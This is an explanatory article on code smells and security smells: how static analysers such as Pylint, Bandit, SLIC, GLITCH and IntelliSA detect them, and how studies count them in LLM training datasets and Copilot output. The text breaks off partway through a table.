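# Code smells and security smells in LLM training data and Copilot suggestions

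## What code smells and security smells are

A code smell is a pattern in source code that suggests a problem of design, style or maintenance without proving that one exists. Examples include a four-hundred-line function and a block of code pasted into five different files. Such code may run correctly, but it tends to be harder to change later. A security smell is a code smell that suggests a security weakness, such as a password written directly into a program.

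The concepts of code smells and security smells are much older than AI-written code. They matter for AI because language models learn programming from published code that contains smells, and because millions of programmers now take suggestions from tools such as GitHub Copilot, an assistant that proposes code inside the editor. Researchers have counted smells both in the code that models learn from and in the code that models write. The usefulness of these counts depends a good deal on how researchers define smells and add them up.

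### Origin of the term

The programmer Kent Beck coined the phrase "code smell", and *Refactoring*, his 1999 book with Martin Fowler, made it popular, as Bergmann (2026) recounts in *Code smells, explained*. To refactor is to restructure working code without changing what it does. Fowler could easily explain how to refactor but struggled to explain when, so he and Beck wrote a chapter of warning signs. The later edition lists 24 of them. The names "Duplicated Code" and "Long Function" are self-explanatory. "Shotgun Surgery" describes a design in which one small change forces edits in many places, and "Feature Envy" describes a function that works mainly with data belonging to another part of the program.

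In *Bad Smells in Code*, Beck and Fowler declined to give exact criteria. In their experience "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition", and readers would have to develop their own sense of how many lines are too many. Some smells can be deliberate. Several well-known designs produce Feature Envy so that the code that changes stays in one place. Beck and Fowler like comments but list them as a smell because heavy commenting often makes up for code that is hard to follow. Contributors to the C2 Wiki's *Code Smell* page, an early discussion among programmers, likewise held that a smell is only a symptom and that somebody still has to look for the cause.

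Half a million files are too many to judge by intuition, so researchers use programs to count smells, and those programs need thresholds. Pylint, a popular checker for Python, by default flags any function with more than five arguments and any line longer than 100 characters. These numbers are conventions, and a sixth argument does not make a sound function bad. People's intuitions also differ. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) cites research in which people agreed poorly about which code has smells. The study compares generated code with human-written solutions to the same tasks, which avoids having to decide how many smells are too many. A tool's count is consistent, but it measures something narrower than what Beck and Fowler had in mind.

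### Smell, weakness and vulnerability

*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) defines security smells as recurring coding patterns that indicate a security weakness and require further inspection. The paper covers infrastructure code, the scripts that set up servers and cloud services. The need for inspection matters because the patterns vary a lot in how alarming they are. The list includes passwords written in the script, but also comments containing "TODO" or "FIXME", which are included because they may reveal unfinished work to an attacker.

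A weakness is the kind of mistake a smell points to. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public, numbered list of weakness types, defines a weakness in *New to CWE* as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. CWE-798, for example, is "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", which means that the programmer wrote a password or key into the source code itself. Each entry describes the mistake, its usual consequences and possible remedies, and gives examples from real products. Other sources use the term more loosely. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects several definitions of *weakness*, one of which amounts to "poor coding practices".

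A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit in a running system. The CVE Program keeps the public register of known vulnerabilities in particular products, and each entry is called a CVE. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) count a weakness as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules also say that organisations that assign CVE numbers should not count any condition that has no security impact.

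One line of code can illustrate all of these terms. Suppose that a programmer writes `ADMIN_PASSWORD = "blue-kettle-7"`.

In the first case, the line is in a test file. An automated test uses the password to log in to a database that the test creates on the programmer's laptop and deletes a second later. The line is a security smell and matches the description of CWE-798, but it is not a vulnerability, because an attacker who learns the password gains nothing unless the programmer has also used it elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues similarly class leaving user names or keys in scripts as a smell and not a vulnerability, because practitioners may do it deliberately and it may not be enough to cause a breach.

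In the second case, the same line protects the administrator's account on a server that anyone on the internet can reach, so it is a vulnerability even if nobody has ever used it. According to MITRE's *CWE-798* entry, this type is serious because every installation of the product has the same password, administrators usually cannot change it, and extracting it from the finished program is often very simple. In December 2026 Hewlett Packard Enterprise fixed two such flaws in its network management software, both with the maximum severity score of 10. One let a stranger log in with full administrative control. The company knew of no exploitation, according to ThreatRoundup's *HPE Left Hardcoded Admin Logins in Its On-Prem Network Manager* (2026).

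In the third case, somebody has found the password and logged in, which makes it an exploited vulnerability and a security incident. The Stuxnet worm used a hard-coded password to log in to a database in an industrial control system, and MITRE lists the case among its examples.

An analyser that inspects only the line itself produces the same flag in all three cases. The cases differ in where the code runs, who can reach it and what somebody did, which the line doesn't show. A program may also be insecure without containing any suspicious pattern, for example if it lets any customer open any other customer's invoices. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* notes that flaws in such "business rules" can be hard for automatic analysis to detect, because finding them requires knowing what the software is supposed to allow.

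### How a static analyser finds a smell

A static analyser is a program that inspects code without running it; programmers call the simpler ones linters. It first parses the code, splitting the text into tokens (names, numbers, brackets and so on) and arranging them in a syntax tree, which records how they nest. For the Python line `eval(input())`, the tree has a call to `eval` at the top and a call to `input` inside it. The analyser then tests each node of the tree against its rules. A typical security rule flags every call to `eval`, because that function runs whatever text it receives as code, and in this line the user types that text. Using the tree makes the rule more accurate than a text search, which would also match the word `eval` in a comment.

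Rahman and colleagues built an analyser of this kind for infrastructure code, and one of their rules is short enough to give in full. Their parser turns the line `auth_uri='http://localhost:5000/v2.0'` into a token with a type (variable), a name and a value. The rule for unencrypted web traffic then flags a token *x* if

(isVariable(*x*) ∨ isProperty(*x*)) ∧ isHTTP(*x*)

The rule requires *x* to be a variable or a property whose value is a web address beginning with "http" rather than the encrypted "https". The researchers derived the rule from examples that included the line above. The rule doesn't consider where the address points. In this line it points to `localhost`, the machine running the script, so an eavesdropper on the network would have nothing to intercept.

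Rules like this match a pattern in one place without tracking where the data came from. *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques* (Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a training dataset. A function launches a small web server by passing the operating system a command that ends in the variable `project_name`. If outsiders can choose that name, they may be able to interfere with the command. The study's security checker flags the call even if the name is a constant that the programmer set two lines earlier.

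Stronger tools mark everything that arrives from outside as untrusted, track it through assignments and function calls, and report a problem if it reaches a dangerous call without an adequate check. The standard example is SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. MITRE's glossary describes it as a sequence in which the code reads an input, fails to check it properly for dangerous characters, inserts it into the text of a query and sends the query to the database server, which processes it. To report this, an analyser has to connect reading the input with sending the query, and the two may happen in different files. A cruder rule that flagged every query containing a variable would catch the same flaw, but it would also flag many harmless queries. Researchers describe this trade-off using precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share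 of real instances that the tool flags.

Research on generated code often uses five tools. Pylint checks Python for probable errors, violations of coding conventions and code that needs restructuring. Bandit checks Python for security smells by running plugins over the syntax tree, and gives a CWE number with each flag. Semgrep covers many languages, and its rules look much like the code they match. SonarQube is a platform that companies run over whole codebases, and it has long labelled maintainability problems "code smells". GitHub's CodeQL converts a codebase into a database and runs queries on it, including queries that trace data from an input to a dangerous call.

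### How a model learns code and Copilot suggests it

Developers of a code model start with a training corpus, a collection of code taken largely from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, and usually remove duplicates and some of the junk. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a piece of this code, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure doesn't distinguish good code from poor code, so a careless pattern becomes probable if thousands of programmers wrote it. Developers then often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and many also reward it for code that passes tests. These later steps can change the code the model writes, but code that passes every test can still contain many smells.

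Copilot connects such a model to a code editor. An extension gathers the text around the programmer's cursor, such as a comment describing what a function should do and the function's first line, and sends it to the model as a prompt. The model continues the text one token at a time, choosing among the probable tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce several different suggestions. The editor displays the result for the programmer to accept or ignore. When Siddiq and colleagues tested Copilot, it offered one suggestion in the editor and up to ten more on request. At that time it ran on Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 adapted to code. Copilot has since moved to much newer models and can also edit several files at once, so a smell count from 2022 describes a very different version of the product.

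### Three ways to count

A flag is one match of one rule at one place in the code. A sample is whatever unit the researchers examine, which may be a file, a function or a suggestion, and a smelly sample is one with at least one flag. Most studies report one or more of three measures:

- the share of smelly samples, which is the number of smelly samples divided by the number of all samples;
- flags per sample, which is the number of flags divided by the number of all samples;
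- flags per thousand lines, often called smell density, which is the number of flags divided by the number of lines, times 1,000.

In an invented set of ten functions, nine have 10 lines each and the tenth has 110, for a total of 200 lines. The long function has 18 flags, two of the short ones have one flag each, and the other seven are clean. With 20 flags in three functions, the share of smelly functions is 30%, the average is 2 flags per function and the density is 100 flags per thousand lines. The table shows how these measures respond to changes in the code.

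| State of the ten functions | Smelly samples | Flags per sample | Flags per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 30% | 2.0 | 100 |
| After fixing the two short smelly functions | 10% | 1.8 | 90 |
| After fixing the long function instead | 20% | 0.2 | 10 |
| After adding 200 clean lines to the original | 30% | 2.0 | 50 |

Fixing two trivial flags cuts the share of smelly samples from 30% to 10% but barely changes the other figures. Fixing the long function removes nine tenths of the flags but only lowers the share from 30% to 20%. Padding the code with harmless lines can halve the density of flags.

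Smell counts also depend on less visible choices about how to count violations and which rules to apply. Paul and colleagues count every violation, but an earlier study they discuss, by Feischl and Kern, counted each type of smell at most once per sample. If all 18 flags in the long function were for overlong lines, Feischl and Kern's method would give 0.3 flags per function instead of 2. Siddiq and colleagues switched off 21 of Pylint's message types, including those for missing documentation and unused imports, because isolated snippets would trigger them constantly or because Pylint could not check them reliably.

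The measures also rank real datasets differently. In the same study, Pylint flagged 97% of the samples in CodeXGlue and only 39% of those in Code Clippy, but Code Clippy had more flags per sample, 24.25 against 11.09. This is because smelly samples in Code Clippy averaged about 62 flags, while those in CodeXGlue averaged about 11. Differences in length may account for much of that gap, since CodeXGlue consists of single functions and Code Clippy draws on whole GitHub repositories. Flags per thousand lines would help settle this, but Siddiq and colleagues do not report them.

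## How catalogues of security smells are built

An analyser can only find smells that are on its list. Some researchers build the list by reading a large amount of code, collecting patterns they consider risky and writing a rule for each. Others adopt the rules of an existing analyser. The best-known catalogue of the first kind covers infrastructure code, while studies of language models have mostly adopted existing rules.

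### Seven smells from 1,726 scripts

In 2016 Akond Rahman, then a doctoral student, found passwords and private keys in scripts for Puppet, a tool that configures servers. The discovery, which Rahman recounts in the blog post *Seven Sins* (2019), raised the question of what else was wrong with such scripts. In *The Seven Sins* (2019), Rahman, Parnin and Williams derived seven security smells from 1,726 Puppet scripts.

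Social scientists use the same method on interview transcripts, reading the material, labelling short passages and then grouping the labels. *Security Smells in Infrastructure as Code Scripts* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with user names. A reader extracts the fragments `'user' => 'admin'` and `username: 'root'` and labels both "hard-coded user name". The reader then merges this label with the one for passwords, since both kinds of fragment reveal login details, and calls the result "hard-coded secret". Finally, the reader looks for a matching weakness in the CWE list and finds two, one for hard-coded credentials and one for hard-coded passwords. The researchers took a match as support for the smell.

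| Smell in Puppet scripts | What it looks like | CWE |
|---|---|---|
| Admin by default | The default user has administrator rights | 250 |
| Empty password | A password of length zero | 258 |
| Hard-coded secret | A user name, password or private key in the script | 798, 259 |
| Suspicious comment | A comment with a bug number or a word such as "todo", "hack" or "later" | 546 |
| Unrestricted IP address | A service bound to 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from any network | 284 |
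| HTTP without TLS | A web address that begins with "http:" | 319 |
| Weak cryptography | Use of MD5 or SHA-1, two algorithms with known attacks | 327, 326 |

The number seven depends on how the smells are grouped. If Rahman had counted user names, passwords and private keys separately, he would have found nine smells in the same scripts.

The catalogue also depends on one reader, because Rahman worked alone when deriving the Puppet smells. Two outside raters with a background in software security then matched the smells to CWE entries, and they chose the same entries for all seven. Their agreement is good evidence that the smells correspond to known weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether another reader would have found the same seven in the scripts.

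The researchers then wrote each smell as a rule over tokens, like the one for unencrypted web traffic, and put the rules into a program called Security Linter for Infrastructure as Code (SLIC). SLIC flagged 21,201 smells in 15,232 scripts from 293 repositories. The researchers reported 1,000 of these to the projects' developers, who replied to 212 of the reports and accepted 148.

### The hard-coded secret rule on a short script

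For Puppet, the rule for hard-coded secrets flags a token *x* if

(isAttribute(*x*) ∨ isVariable(*x*)) ∧ (isUser(*x*.name) ∨ isPassword(*x*.name) ∨ isPvtKey(*x*.name)) ∧ length(*x*.value) > 0

*x* must be an attribute or variable with a non-empty value and a name that suggests a user name, password or private key. A keyword search checks the name. The only keyword for user names is "user". The keywords for passwords are "pwd", "pass" and "password", and for private keys the name must combine "pvt" or "priv" with a word such as "key", "cert" or "secret".

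Here is an invented script of four lines:

```
$db_password = 'v7-harbour-lamp'
$user_guide  = '/usr/share/doc/guide.txt'
$api_token   = '9f31c0aa72'
$db_port     = '5432'
```

The rule correctly flags the first line, because the name contains "password" and the value is a real password. It also flags the second line, because `user_guide` contains "user", but the value is only the location of a help file. The third line contains a secret that would let a stranger use a paid service, but the rule does not flag it because its name matches none of the keywords. The rule does not flag the fourth line, which is harmless. One of the two flags is correct and the rule finds one of the two secrets, so precision and recall are both 50%.

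The three conditions check the type of token, its name and whether it has a value, but not what the value is. The rule therefore works well where programmers name things predictably. Adding "token" to the keywords would catch the third line but also flag every harmless variable with "token" in its name.

### Ansible and Chef

Ansible and Chef do much the same job as Puppet, in different languages. For the replication, Rahman and a second doctoral student each read the same 1,101 Ansible scripts and 855 Chef scripts and drew up separate lists of smells, which differed noticeably. For Ansible, one found four smells and the other six, and for Chef, one found seven and the other nine. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.6 for Ansible and 0.5 for Chef. After discussion, they settled on six smells for Ansible and eight for Chef.

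Two of the smells were new. "No integrity check" means a script downloads software without verifying that nobody has tampered with it. "Missing default" means a script chooses between listed cases but has no instruction for any other input, which could trigger an error message that reveals information about the system to an attacker.

The researchers built a second linter, SLAC, and ran it on 50,323 scripts, where it produced 46,600 flags. The hard-coded secret rule accounts for 30,494 of them, or about 65%. Most of these are not passwords. In the Ansible scripts, 56% of the hard-coded secrets were keys, 37% were user names and 7% were passwords, so counting them all as passwords would overestimate the number of exposed Ansible passwords about fourteenfold.

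To test a linter, researchers need a set of scripts in which people have already marked the smells. Rahman and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to label 96 Ansible and 76 Chef scripts. Rahman then settled their disagreements and added the smells they had missed. The students had found only 7 of the final 24 Ansible smells and 26 of the final 67 Chef smells. SLAC's precision and recall against the final labels averaged 90% or more, but many of those labels came from Rahman, who had designed the linter's rules. A second round is more reassuring because a doctoral student at another university labelled new scripts, Rahman found nothing to add, and SLAC scored about as well.

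### One set of rules for three languages

SLIC and SLAC had similar definitions but separate code for each language, so they treated equivalent scripts differently. Saavedra and Ferreira (2022), in *GLITCH*, give an example from a Chef script:

```
server_root_password = node['mysql']['server_root_password']
```

This line fetches a password from the configuration, so the script contains no secret. SLAC flagged it anyway because the name contains "password" and the value is not empty. When Saavedra and Ferreira rewrote the script in Puppet, SLIC reported nothing, and SLAC reported nothing for an Ansible version. In a comparison of smell counts between languages, this difference in detection would have looked like a difference in how programmers write code.

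Their tool, GLITCH, first translates every script into a common representation, so Saavedra and Ferreira could write each rule once. In this representation, a project contains modules, a module contains scripts, and a script contains tasks, each with named attributes and values. The representation also records whether a value refers to a variable. They made the rule for hard-coded secrets ignore values that do, which removes the false flag in the Chef script. Their rule for unencrypted web traffic also exempts addresses on the local machine, so `auth_uri='http://localhost:5000/v2.0'` no longer triggers it.

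GLITCH covers nine smells, and Saavedra and Ferreira ran it on 196,755 scripts with about 12.3 million lines. Users can change its keywords, which affect the results considerably. The improved version has a longer keyword list for suspicious comments, including "debug" and "solve", and its precision for that smell in Chef scripts was lower than SLAC's. For hard-coded secrets in Ansible scripts, better keywords raised precision from 32% to 42%.

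Saavedra and Ferreira also made new answer keys by having three people label each set of scripts independently. When they relabelled the Ansible scripts from the replication, SLAC's average precision on them was 67%, well below what its makers had reported. Of the lines that at least one labeller had marked, all three gave the same label to only 13% for Ansible, 17% for Puppet and 20% for Chef. The researchers kept a smell if two of the three had marked it. In a study by Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2025), at least one of three inspectors dissented in 46.3% of the smell cases in infrastructure code, compared with 1.6% in traditional source code. Hard-coded secrets and empty passwords were among the smells that people interpreted most differently. I would therefore treat any precision figure for these tools as a measure of agreement with a particular group of labellers.

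### A neural model that filters the flags

Mei and Fu (2026), in *IntelliSA*, started from the flags that GLITCH still gets wrong. Their example is a Puppet line, `$db_user = pick($ironic_hash['db_user'], 'ironic')`, which looks up a database user name and uses "ironic" if it finds none. GLITCH flags the line because the variable's name contains "user" and the fallback is plain text. Mei and Fu call this a false positive because a default user name reveals little. The flag is arguably correct under the 2019 definition, which counts user names as secrets.

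IntelliSA leaves the rules unchanged and adds a filter after them. Mei and Fu ran GLITCH on a separate collection of scripts and used a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to label each flag as right or wrong, given the matching rule and the neighbouring lines. They then used 1,840 of these labels to train a much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, which can run on a company's own machines. When GLITCH flags a line, the small model keeps or discards the flag based on that line alone. It filters flags only for the four smells on which GLITCH is least precise: hard-coded secrets, suspicious comments, HTTP without TLS and weak cryptography.

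The table compares the two tools on Saavedra and Ferreira's answer keys, which contain 213 smells after Mei and Fu removed a duplicate.

| Language | Precision, GLITCH | Precision, IntelliSA | Recall, GLITCH | Recall, IntelliSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet | 42% | 85% | 94% | 85% |
| Ansible | 74% | 95% | 98% | 82% |
| Chef | 60% | 88% | 73% | 68% |

Precision rises a lot, but recall falls in all three languages. The filter can only remove flags, so it cannot raise recall. IntelliSA also misses any weakness that GLITCH has no rule for and any secret that GLITCH's keywords don't match.

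### Sixty-two categories from security fixes

War, Nikiema and colleagues (2025) collected new code to build a longer catalogue in *Security smells in infrastructure as code*. They covered seven tools, including Terraform, which many companies use to set up cloud services. They searched GitHub for repairs described with phrases such as "fix security", found 2,384 changes, and took the version of each script from before the repair. They kept code in which Snyk, a commercial security scanner, also reported a problem, and selected 1,050 snippets, 150 for each tool.

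Two language models did the first round of labelling. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the old code, the repaired code and the programmer's note about the change, and proposed a CVE entry, which the researchers could trace to a CWE type. GPT-4o received only the two versions of the code, described the smell and grouped the descriptions into named categories. The researchers reviewed the output by hand and judged the two sets of categories consistent in 95% of cases. They ended up with 62 categories.

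The new categories are narrower and cover more tools, so the increase from seven to 62 mostly doesn't measure how many more dangers there are. "Outdated dependencies" and "outdated software version" are separate entries, and the published detection rules for "command injection" and "code injection" are identical. "Inadequate naming convention" is mainly a maintenance problem. Some of the labelling is also doubtful. In one example from War and colleagues, the model classed the Ansible setting `no_log: true` as "insecure logging" because the setting keeps passwords and other sensitive information out of the log, which is its purpose.

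War and colleagues also had GPT-4o write detection rules for existing linters, and checked the rules for the ten most common categories. The rules they corrected by hand for Ansible, Puppet and SaltStack had a precision of 100%. The uncorrected rules for Chef, Vagrant and Pulumi averaged 20%, 25% and 59%, and many of those for Terraform did not run. Even the 100% scores come from an easy test, because all 212 test snippets contained a smell, so no rule could raise a false alarm on a clean script.

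### Borrowing a tool's rule list

War and colleagues used Snyk to select their snippets, so their catalogue came partly from an existing tool. Siddiq and colleagues relied on existing tools for their whole catalogue, running Pylint and Bandit and counting each type of message as a type of smell. This saved them from reading thousands of files to find patterns, but they still had to decide which messages made sense for training data.

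Siddiq and colleagues switched off 21 Pylint message types. Thirteen concern imports, the lines that load code from elsewhere. Four concern documentation, and the other four concern blank space and naming style. They also ignored Pylint's "fatal" messages, which mean that Pylint could not process the file.

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta et al., 2025) took its catalogue from Semgrep. It used 686 rules, of which 582 concern security. About 85% of the kinds of problems a scan could distinguish were therefore security problems, regardless of the code being scanned.

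The same caution applies to the number of types that a study finds. Siddiq and colleagues report 264 types of code smell and 44 types of security smell in three training datasets. A type counts if its rule matches at least once. The datasets contain 508,707 Python files, so even a rule that matches one file in 100,000 would probably match somewhere. As a collection grows, the number of types found approaches the number of rules that can match anything, so the total partly depends on how many rules the tool has.

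The number of types a study reports also depends on how finely the tool's developers divided their rules. Pylint has separate messages for imports in the wrong order, imports in the wrong position and imports that belong together but are apart, though someone reading the code might call all of these untidy imports. Bandit has separate rules for a password in an ordinary string, in a function call and as a function's default value. *The Seven Sins* would count all of these as a single smell, along with user names and private keys. So finding 264 types in one study and seven in another does not mean that the first body of code is worse or more varied. It would be more useful to report how many rules were active, how many matched and how often each one matched.

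### What each way can miss

A catalogue derived from code can miss smells that the code contains. *The Seven Sins* has no entry for missing integrity checks or missing defaults in Puppet scripts. Rahman and the second reader added both to the catalogue only when they examined other languages. Saavedra and Ferreira then checked for all nine smells in a Puppet collection almost identical to the one SLIC had scanned, and GLITCH flagged both types there. SLIC had reported neither because it had no rule for them.

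War and colleagues built their catalogue from repairs, so they could only collect weaknesses that somebody had noticed, fixed and described in recognisable words. In their breakdown by tool, exposure of sensitive information typically makes up 1% or less of the smells, whereas hard-coded secrets make up about 65% of SLAC's flags. The definitions differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, one would expect a gap this large if programmers often leave secrets in scripts and seldom publish a change that announces the repair.

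When researchers borrow a list of smells from an analysis tool, they inherit the gaps its developers left. The developers wrote rules for patterns they thought of and could detect with reasonable effort, which may have little to do with how common or dangerous those patterns are in a training corpus. The tools also expect complete projects. Siddiq and colleagues ran Pylint on isolated samples and had to switch off its import checks, so their counts exclude the problems those checks detect.

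Borrowed lists are much easier to reuse, though. Anyone can install Pylint 2.13.8 and Bandit 1.7.4, disable the same messages and repeat the scan. Saavedra and Ferreira asked for the original answer keys for Chef and Puppet, but the files were on computing clusters that Rahman could no longer access, so they had to make their own.

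## What scans of training data found

Between 2022 and 2025, four research teams examined public collections of code used to train language models. Three ran analysers and counted flags. In one study, 97% of the samples in a dataset had at least one flag, and in another only 5% did. This difference mostly reflects which rules the researchers applied and how they prepared the code. The fourth team checked each file's later history and found thousands that programmers had since changed to fix a publicly known vulnerability.

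### The collections and the counts

Siddiq and colleagues chose their three datasets because a community project had used them to train an open-source imitation of Copilot. Together, the datasets contain 508,707 Python samples. APPS has 117,232 solutions to 5,000 problems from programming competitions and job interviews. Code Clippy has 139,655 files, many of them from GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". CodeXGlue has 251,820 single functions. It is a filtered version of CodeSearchNet, a widely used collection of GitHub functions with descriptions of what they do.

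Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, extracted about 73 million documented Python functions from The Stack, a six-terabyte collection of public code in 30 languages. They required a description of at least ten words, removed tests, empty placeholders and long functions, and deleted comments. They set aside 4,413,130 of the remaining 5.5 million functions for training and scanned these with Semgrep, which flagged 219,723 (4.98%). Another 37,253 contained syntax errors.

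Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, ran SonarQube on the Python part of CodeSearchNet, which has about 450,000 functions. SonarQube raised 203,180 flags for the ten most common types of smell. The researchers give the number of flags of each type but not the number of functions with at least one flag.

| Collection | Tool | Samples | Samples with a flag | Flags per sample |
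|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Pylint | 117,232 solutions | 69% | 4.44 |
| Code Clippy | Pylint | 139,655 files | 39% | 24.25 |
| CodeXGlue | Pylint | 251,820 functions | 97% | 11.09 |
| The Stack (selected functions) | Semgrep | 4,413,130 functions | 5% | 0.07 |
| CodeSearchNet | SonarQube | about 450,000 functions | not given | 0.45 (ten commonest types) |

### Why 97% and 5% can both be right

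The CodeXGlue and CodeSearchNet rows cover much the same code, since one dataset is a filtered version of the other. Pylint produced 11.09 flags per function and SonarQube 0.45, a 25-fold difference. Including the rarer smell types that Xue and colleagues left off their list would not close the gap, because the tenth type on the list has only 195 flags and none of the missing types can have more.

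For this body of code, the choice of tool affects the results far more than the choice of sample. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) ran Bandit on 113,811 functions from CodeSearchNet, and it flagged 6.1% of them. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit on CodeXGlue, and it flagged 5.0%.

A short invented function shows how the tools diverge:

```
def to_text(rows):
  return json.dumps(rows)
```

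Pylint flags the second line twice, once for indenting with two spaces instead of the conventional four and once for using the name `json`, which the sample never defines. The original file probably began with `import json`, but whoever extracted the function for the dataset left that line out. Improta and colleagues would have run the function through Black, a code formatter, which would have fixed the indentation. Semgrep would then most likely have reported nothing. The function works equally well either way, but it would count as smelly in the first study and clean in the second.

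Flags like these two make up most of the Pylint results. To rank the messages, Siddiq and colleagues calculated each message's flags per sample in each of the three datasets and added the three figures. The total for all Pylint messages is about 39.8, and four messages account for 80% of it.

| Pylint message | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined variable | 10.3 | 26% |
| Bad indentation | 10.1 | 25% |
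| Statement with no effect | 7.4 | 19% |
| Line too long | 4.0 | 10% |

Improta and colleagues attribute the gap between their 5% and the earlier percentages to indentation and line length, which Black had already standardised in their data. This explains part of the gap, since Pylint's messages about indentation and line length make up about a third of the Pylint total. But Black probably made little difference to the 5%. The Semgrep rules in the study cover security, correctness, best practice, compatibility, maintainability and performance, but not layout, so they would not have flagged most badly indented lines even without Black.

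Siddiq and colleagues point out that bad indentation and overlong lines were also the most common flags in their categories in an earlier study of complete machine-learning projects, so these flags are not simply a by-product of building datasets. Many programmers use a different layout from the one Pylint checks for. Some of the indentation flags in CodeXGlue may still come from how the functions were extracted. A function that belongs to a class is normally indented four spaces and its body eight. If the dataset's makers moved only the first line to the margin, the body would still be indented eight spaces instead of four, and Pylint could flag line after line.

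### Flags that extraction creates

The most common message, "undefined variable", belongs to Pylint's error category, which covers problems that may crash a program. By the same scoring, it accounts for about 96% of that category. Siddiq and colleagues attribute it to the way people build datasets, since a function taken from an arbitrary place in a project loses the definitions it relies on. In their example from CodeXGlue, a function that disconnects from a device's console uses `pexpect.TIMEOUT` to handle the case where the device takes too long to respond. The function doesn't load the `pexpect` library itself, so Pylint reports an error in code that may have worked in its original file.

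Based on the published totals, CodeXGlue has between 2.6 and 3.0 such flags per function, about a quarter of all its flags. Almost every function in a dataset like this can end up with at least one, because useful functions call other parts of their program and the dataset contains only the function itself.

Extraction cannot explain all of these flags, though. The same totals imply that about two thirds of the score for undefined variables comes from Code Clippy, which consists of whole files and has roughly seven of these flags per sample. Siddiq and colleagues do not break these down. Some may come from old code, because Python 3 dropped several names that were built into Python 2. Others may come from lines that import everything in a library without listing the names, since Pylint cannot identify those names unless it can inspect the library.

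When a model trains on isolated functions, its training data contains code that uses `pexpect` without importing it. A flag on such an extracted function is accurate for the training sample but not for the original project, so whether it counts as an error depends on which of the two a researcher is studying.

Semgrep's results have a similar problem on a smaller scale. About a fifth of the functions it flagged in The Stack have maintainability issues. Most of these issues are lines such as `return self.is_ready`, where the programmer may have forgotten the parentheses that call a function. The line is probably a mistake if `is_ready` is a function, but it is fine if `is_ready` is a stored value. The class definition would show which it is, but Improta and colleagues scanned functions without their classes.

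### What the remaining flags are about

Of the 203,180 flags in Xue and colleagues' SonarQube results, 133,323 (66%) are for names that break the naming convention, a check that Siddiq and colleagues had switched off in Pylint. In Python, the convention for variables and functions is lower-case words with underscores, as in `user_name`. Xue and colleagues take these flags as a sign of "inconsistent and unclear identifiers", but the rule checks only the form of a name. It flags `userName`, which is clear, and accepts uninformative names such as `x2`.

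The rest of the list is closer to what Beck and Fowler meant by a smell. SonarQube flagged 33,926 functions, at most 7.5% of the dataset, as hard to follow because of deep nesting or many branches. It produced 12,967 flags for functions that are too long or take too many parameters, including one with 20 parameters. Another 10,509 flags mark old code that somebody turned into a comment instead of deleting. Without the naming rule, the average falls from 0.45 flags per function to 0.16.

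In the Semgrep scan of The Stack, violations of best practice made up about 53% of the issues. The most frequent is opening a file without specifying its text encoding, which can garble accented letters when the program moves to another computer. Another is requesting a web page without a time limit, so the program may wait forever if the server never responds. Semgrep rated 80% of the issues as warnings and 18% as errors, the more serious grade. Flagged functions had an average of 1.4 issues.

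Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, used a score threshold instead of counting every sample with at least one flag. They started with about 41 million Python samples from The Stack v2, the much larger successor to The Stack, and removed the 9.7% that did not compile under Python 3.10. They then gave each remaining sample a Pylint score from 0 to 10, with an added penalty for excessive comments, and discarded those below 7, which were 34.3% of the rest. In total, about two samples in five failed one of the two tests. This proportion falls between the 5% and the 97%, and all three figures depend on where the researchers set the threshold.

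### Security smells and the case of Code Clippy

The published figures for security smells are much lower. Bandit flagged 1.6% of the samples in APPS, 5.0% in CodeXGlue and 10.3% in Code Clippy. In the scan of The Stack, about 20% of the 219,723 flagged functions, or roughly 44,000, had a security issue. That is 1.0% of all the functions scanned.

The highest of these figures, for Code Clippy, needs two corrections. The first concerns the denominator. Bandit failed to parse 74,192 of the 139,655 files. Siddiq and colleagues found that files with Python's ".py" ending often contained something else, such as formatted text or notebooks, which mix code with text and results. An unreadable file can't have a flag, but it still counted towards the total. Leaving these files out gives:

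139,655 − 74,192 = 65,463 readable files

14,353 flagged files ÷ 65,463 = 21.9%

Bandit flagged more than a fifth of the files it could read. Excluding unreadable files hardly changes the results for the other datasets, because Bandit failed on only 4.5% of APPS and 0.8% of CodeXGlue.

The same problem probably distorts Code Clippy's Pylint result of 39%, the lowest share of the three. Pylint has a specific error message for invalid syntax. One such message for each of the 74,192 files would have made it the second most common error, but it is not in the top five. The study therefore seems to have counted most of the unreadable files as free of smells. If Pylint failed on the same files as Bandit, it flagged 83% of the readable ones, which would be the second-highest share of the three.

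The second correction concerns the rule "assert used", which accounts for 66,247 (75%) of Bandit's 87,766 flags in Code Clippy. An `assert` statement stops the program if a condition is false. Bandit flags it because Python can run in an optimised mode that skips these statements, so a page protected by `assert user.is_admin` would lose that protection. But `assert` is also the standard way to check results in automated tests, which whole repositories usually include. One of Siddiq and colleagues' examples, from a puzzle solution in APPS, uses it to confirm that a difference between two letters isn't negative, in code that has nothing to protect.

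Without this rule, 21,519 flags remain, and Code Clippy's average drops from 0.63 to 0.15 flags per file. The table shows all three datasets with both corrections applied.

| Dataset | Security flags per sample | Without "assert used" | Without "assert used", readable samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
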